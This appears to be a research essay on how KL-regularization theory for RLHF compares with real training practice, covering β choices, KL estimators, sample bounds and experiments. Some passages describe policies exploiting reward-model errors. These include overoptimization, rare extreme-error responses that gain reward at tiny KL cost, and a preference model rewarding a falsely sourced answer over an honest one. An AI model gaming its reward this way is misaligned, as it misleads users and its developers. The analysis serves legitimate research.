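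For reasoning tasks, the number of labels may also be the wrong quantity to measure. The theory uses it because the learner has to estimate an unknown reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward in reasoning training as an oracle verifier, which checks a response against the known answer. The developer needs problems with known answers, but can then score any number of responses automatically. The bounds don't account for most of the remaining difficulty, which lies in finding correct responses and training the network to produce them.

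### Where training departs from the theory

The theorems assume the learner outputs the exact Gibbs policy for its estimated reward. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The Gibbs policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then 1/(2β²), which is 50 at β = 0.1, 1,250 at β = 0.02 and 500,000 at β = 0.001. Real rewards are bounded, so the last figure is unrealistic, but the KL divergence in Anthropic's runs typically stayed below 100.

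Anthropic's paper also lets readers estimate whether the penalty limited training, because reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. If the total gain was G at a divergence of 100, the next unit of divergence would add about G/200. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that unit equals the added reward only if G is 0.2, which corresponds to a win rate of just 55% against the starting model. If G was larger, training ended before the penalty could stop the policy from moving further, so other settings, such as the number of steps, determined the final divergence.

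Shah and colleagues show that the KL penalty in training code can differ from the one in J. The code estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and an estimate with the correct average can still have the wrong gradient. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient, but adding it directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty does not pull the policy towards the reference at any β. The estimate that GRPO usually adds to the loss gives the gradient of *forward* KL at each token.

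*DeepSeek-R1* replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps in its 32-billion-parameter run. If training reached the Gibbs policy before each replacement, m stages would produce a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(m·r/β). This is the optimal policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/m, so the penalty would slow the policy's movement away from that reference without limiting how far it could eventually move.

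The number of training episodes cannot be used as n in the bounds. The reward model scores the episodes, so they add no human labels, and repeating a prompt provides less information about the range of prompts users write than a new one would. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 different prompts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a million episodes on 116,722 prompts, or 8.56 passes over the data.

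A wrong reward class can leave a permanent error in the learned reward. Anthropic's preference models, for example, scored a subtly inaccurate answer that claimed to come from a Google search far above one that admitted not knowing. With a permanent reward error of ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.02, the earlier floor of order ζ²/β is 0.5, five times ζ, so the quadratic bound gives no protection at such a small coefficient.

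The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues had 6 billion parameters. If log N equaled that number, the fast-rate formula would require 3 × 10¹³ labels at β = 0.02 and ε = 0.01. Reward models evidently learn from far fewer labels, so their effective complexity must be much smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

### Do fast rates explain the sample efficiency of RLHF?

In their paper on logarithmic regret, Zhao and colleagues argue that KL-regularized training needs fewer samples than standard deep reinforcement learning. They cite Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek-R1, which improved substantially with "only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps". They also cite chatbots trained with DPO and similar methods on fewer than 100,000 samples.

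Anthropic's β of 0.001 is too small for the fast rate to explain its result. At this β, the fast-rate bound is tighter than the slow-rate bound only after about a million labels per unit of log N. With 50,000 labels and log N = 1, the fast rate bounds the gap at 0.02 and the slow rate bounds it at 0.0045. The fast rate does not explain the result of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek run either. That run also used far more data than its step count suggests, since each step used 512 scored responses, and 2,000 steps would use about a million.

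The DPO chatbots fit the explanation better. Ignoring coverage and constants, the fast rate applies with β = 0.1 and 100,000 comparisons if log N is below about 1,000.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* describes several projects that did well without a KL penalty, which is further evidence against the claim that the penalty is the main source of efficiency. Small learning rates and short training can also keep a policy near its starting point, but they do not guarantee the exact Gibbs form that the fast-rate proofs rely on.

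A strong starting model is a simpler explanation. In their first paper, Zhao and colleagues note that sampling several responses from the reference model and keeping the best one is competitive with well-tuned PPO on open-ended conversation. This method stays close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 for the best of 16 responses. Anthropic's paper likewise suggests that its learning curves resemble those of selecting good samples from the initial model. If the starting model already produces good responses fairly often, a learner may need few labels under any objective.

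An experiment could test the two explanations separately. A large reward model would replace human labelers, so that the true reward of every response is known. Researchers would train policies from the same starting model on between 1,000 and a million labels, at several values of β, and optimize each policy thoroughly. They could estimate J for each policy as its average true reward minus β times its average log-ratio. They could then fit both J(π*) and the rate at which J approaches it as the number of labels grows, so they would not need to know π* itself.

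The theory predicts that the gap falls first like 1/√n and then like 1/n, and that halving β quadruples the n at which the rate changes. Repeating the experiment with a weaker starting model would show how much the starting model matters. Both explanations could be partly right.

Nobody seems to have tested the predicted rates with a language model. Wu et al. and others tested them only on small simulated problems or MNIST. Xiong et al. and Chen et al. trained language models, but they compared algorithms and did not measure how the regularized gap shrinks as n grows.

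### Overoptimization and heavy-tailed errors

Developers usually choose β for reasons the bounds leave out, such as limiting overoptimization of a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied overoptimization in 2022, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. The gold score eventually fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

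Anthropic's researchers found a similar pattern by training separate preference models on two halves of their data. They trained policies on one model's scores and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed at first but later diverged, and larger preference models were more robust.

The best β depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that reducing β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while a 70-billion-parameter one was more robust and did better at a smaller β. We would expect this if the penalty mainly guards against errors in the reward model. The best β also depends on the benchmark, since AlpacaEval scores were highest at the smallest β. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, and the reward models were also trained on GPT-4's preferences.

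No β is large enough if the reward model's errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, a problem that Kwa and colleagues analysed in 2024. Suppose that under the reference policy the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could produce a response with an error above one million once in 10,000 responses and otherwise match the reference policy. Its estimated reward would rise by about 100, but its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only 0.003 and its true quality would hardly change. A larger β only shifts the policy toward rarer and more extreme errors.

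When the reward error has thinner tails, a KL penalty can keep the policy from exploiting it. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Giving responses with errors that large a small extra probability δ raises both the estimated reward and the KL divergence by about δt, so a β above 1 removes the incentive to favor them. Zhao and colleagues note that developers can also clip the learned reward, which limits the size of any error.

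A small KL divergence from the reference model does not guarantee ordinary behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows, in a theorem and in experiments with a language model, that when the reference model predicts human actions, a simple policy can behave very differently from a human while its divergence from the reference model stays quite small.

### Experiments that vary β

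Some experiments show that a penalty can improve the reward itself. *SuperHF* (2023) varied β from 0 to 0.4 and kept all other settings fixed. The average reward was −2.86 at β = 0, −2.77 at 0.1, −1.85 at 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. With exact optimization, the reward the policy maximizes could only fall as β rises. The paper attributes the low rewards at small β to unstable training.

Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1. Among the configurations that trained stably, those with a lower β performed better. The Gibbs formula predicts part of this result. For a problem that the reference model solves 10% of the time, the optimal policy succeeds 23% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 0.3 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. Lowering β below 0.1 can hardly improve the optimal policy, so any further gain must come from how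 training proceeds.

The method of computing the penalty also mattered. For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, the version with the correct gradient beat the usual GRPO version by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. Using the GRPO estimate in the reward instead of the loss made training collapse at every β. In asynchronous training, where the responses come from older versions of the policy, a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilized some runs that were unstable without one.

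Experiments with smaller coefficients disagree about whether to keep the penalty:

- *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) varied the penalty on tokens that the model predicts with confidence. Scores on a coding benchmark were 26.6 without it, 29.4 at 0.001 and 26.2 at 0.005. Without the penalty, the output became more repetitive.
- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without a penalty, but that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this.
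- The developers of Skywork-OR1 found that a penalty held the policy too close to the reference model and that its score on a mathematics competition stopped improving, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*.

At β = 0.0001, even a KL divergence of 100 subtracts only 0.01 from the reward. A penalty this weak barely changes which policy is optimal, so its benefit probably comes from more stable training. None of these experiments varied the number of labels together with β, so they do not test the predicted rates.

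### What developers can use

Developers should report β together with the scale of the reward, because the coefficient means little without it. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) took its β of 0.02 from Ouyang and colleagues. If a new reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the same β gives a penalty half as strong relative to the reward. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead chose 0.02 and 0.03 because training with these values improved the score from a gold reward model. It would also help to report any reward normalization, how the KL divergence was estimated, where it enters the training objective, and the divergence the final policy reached.

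The bounds also suggest that halving β doubles the number of labels required while β is well above ε, but changes it little once β is below ε. At such small values, the developer can choose β for stability or final performance rather than to save labels.

The most practical advice is to collect some of the labels on responses from a partly trained policy. Two-stage sampling does this for its second batch, which then includes more of the responses that the final policy will have to choose among. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale, repeatedly collecting comparisons on responses from its best current policies and retraining the preference model on the old and new data together. It used several versions of the policy at once because RLHF tends to make a single policy's responses less varied.

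Xiong and colleagues tested this idea by comparing two methods that used the same number of labels, with β = 0.1 and a gold reward model as the labeler. DPO trained on 77,000 comparisons from a fixed dataset reached an average gold reward of 2.15. A method that started with 25,000 of these comparisons and collected 52,000 more over three rounds reached 2.67.

Much of this improvement was possible without new labels. Another of their methods reached 2.59 by training a reward model on the fixed dataset and using it to label new responses from a series of policies with gradually decreasing β. The gradual decrease also makes sampling practical. If the best response's reward is 1 above a typical one, rejection sampling directly from the Gibbs policy at β = 0.1 accepts only about one response in 22,000. With 11 intermediate steps, each step accepts about 40%.
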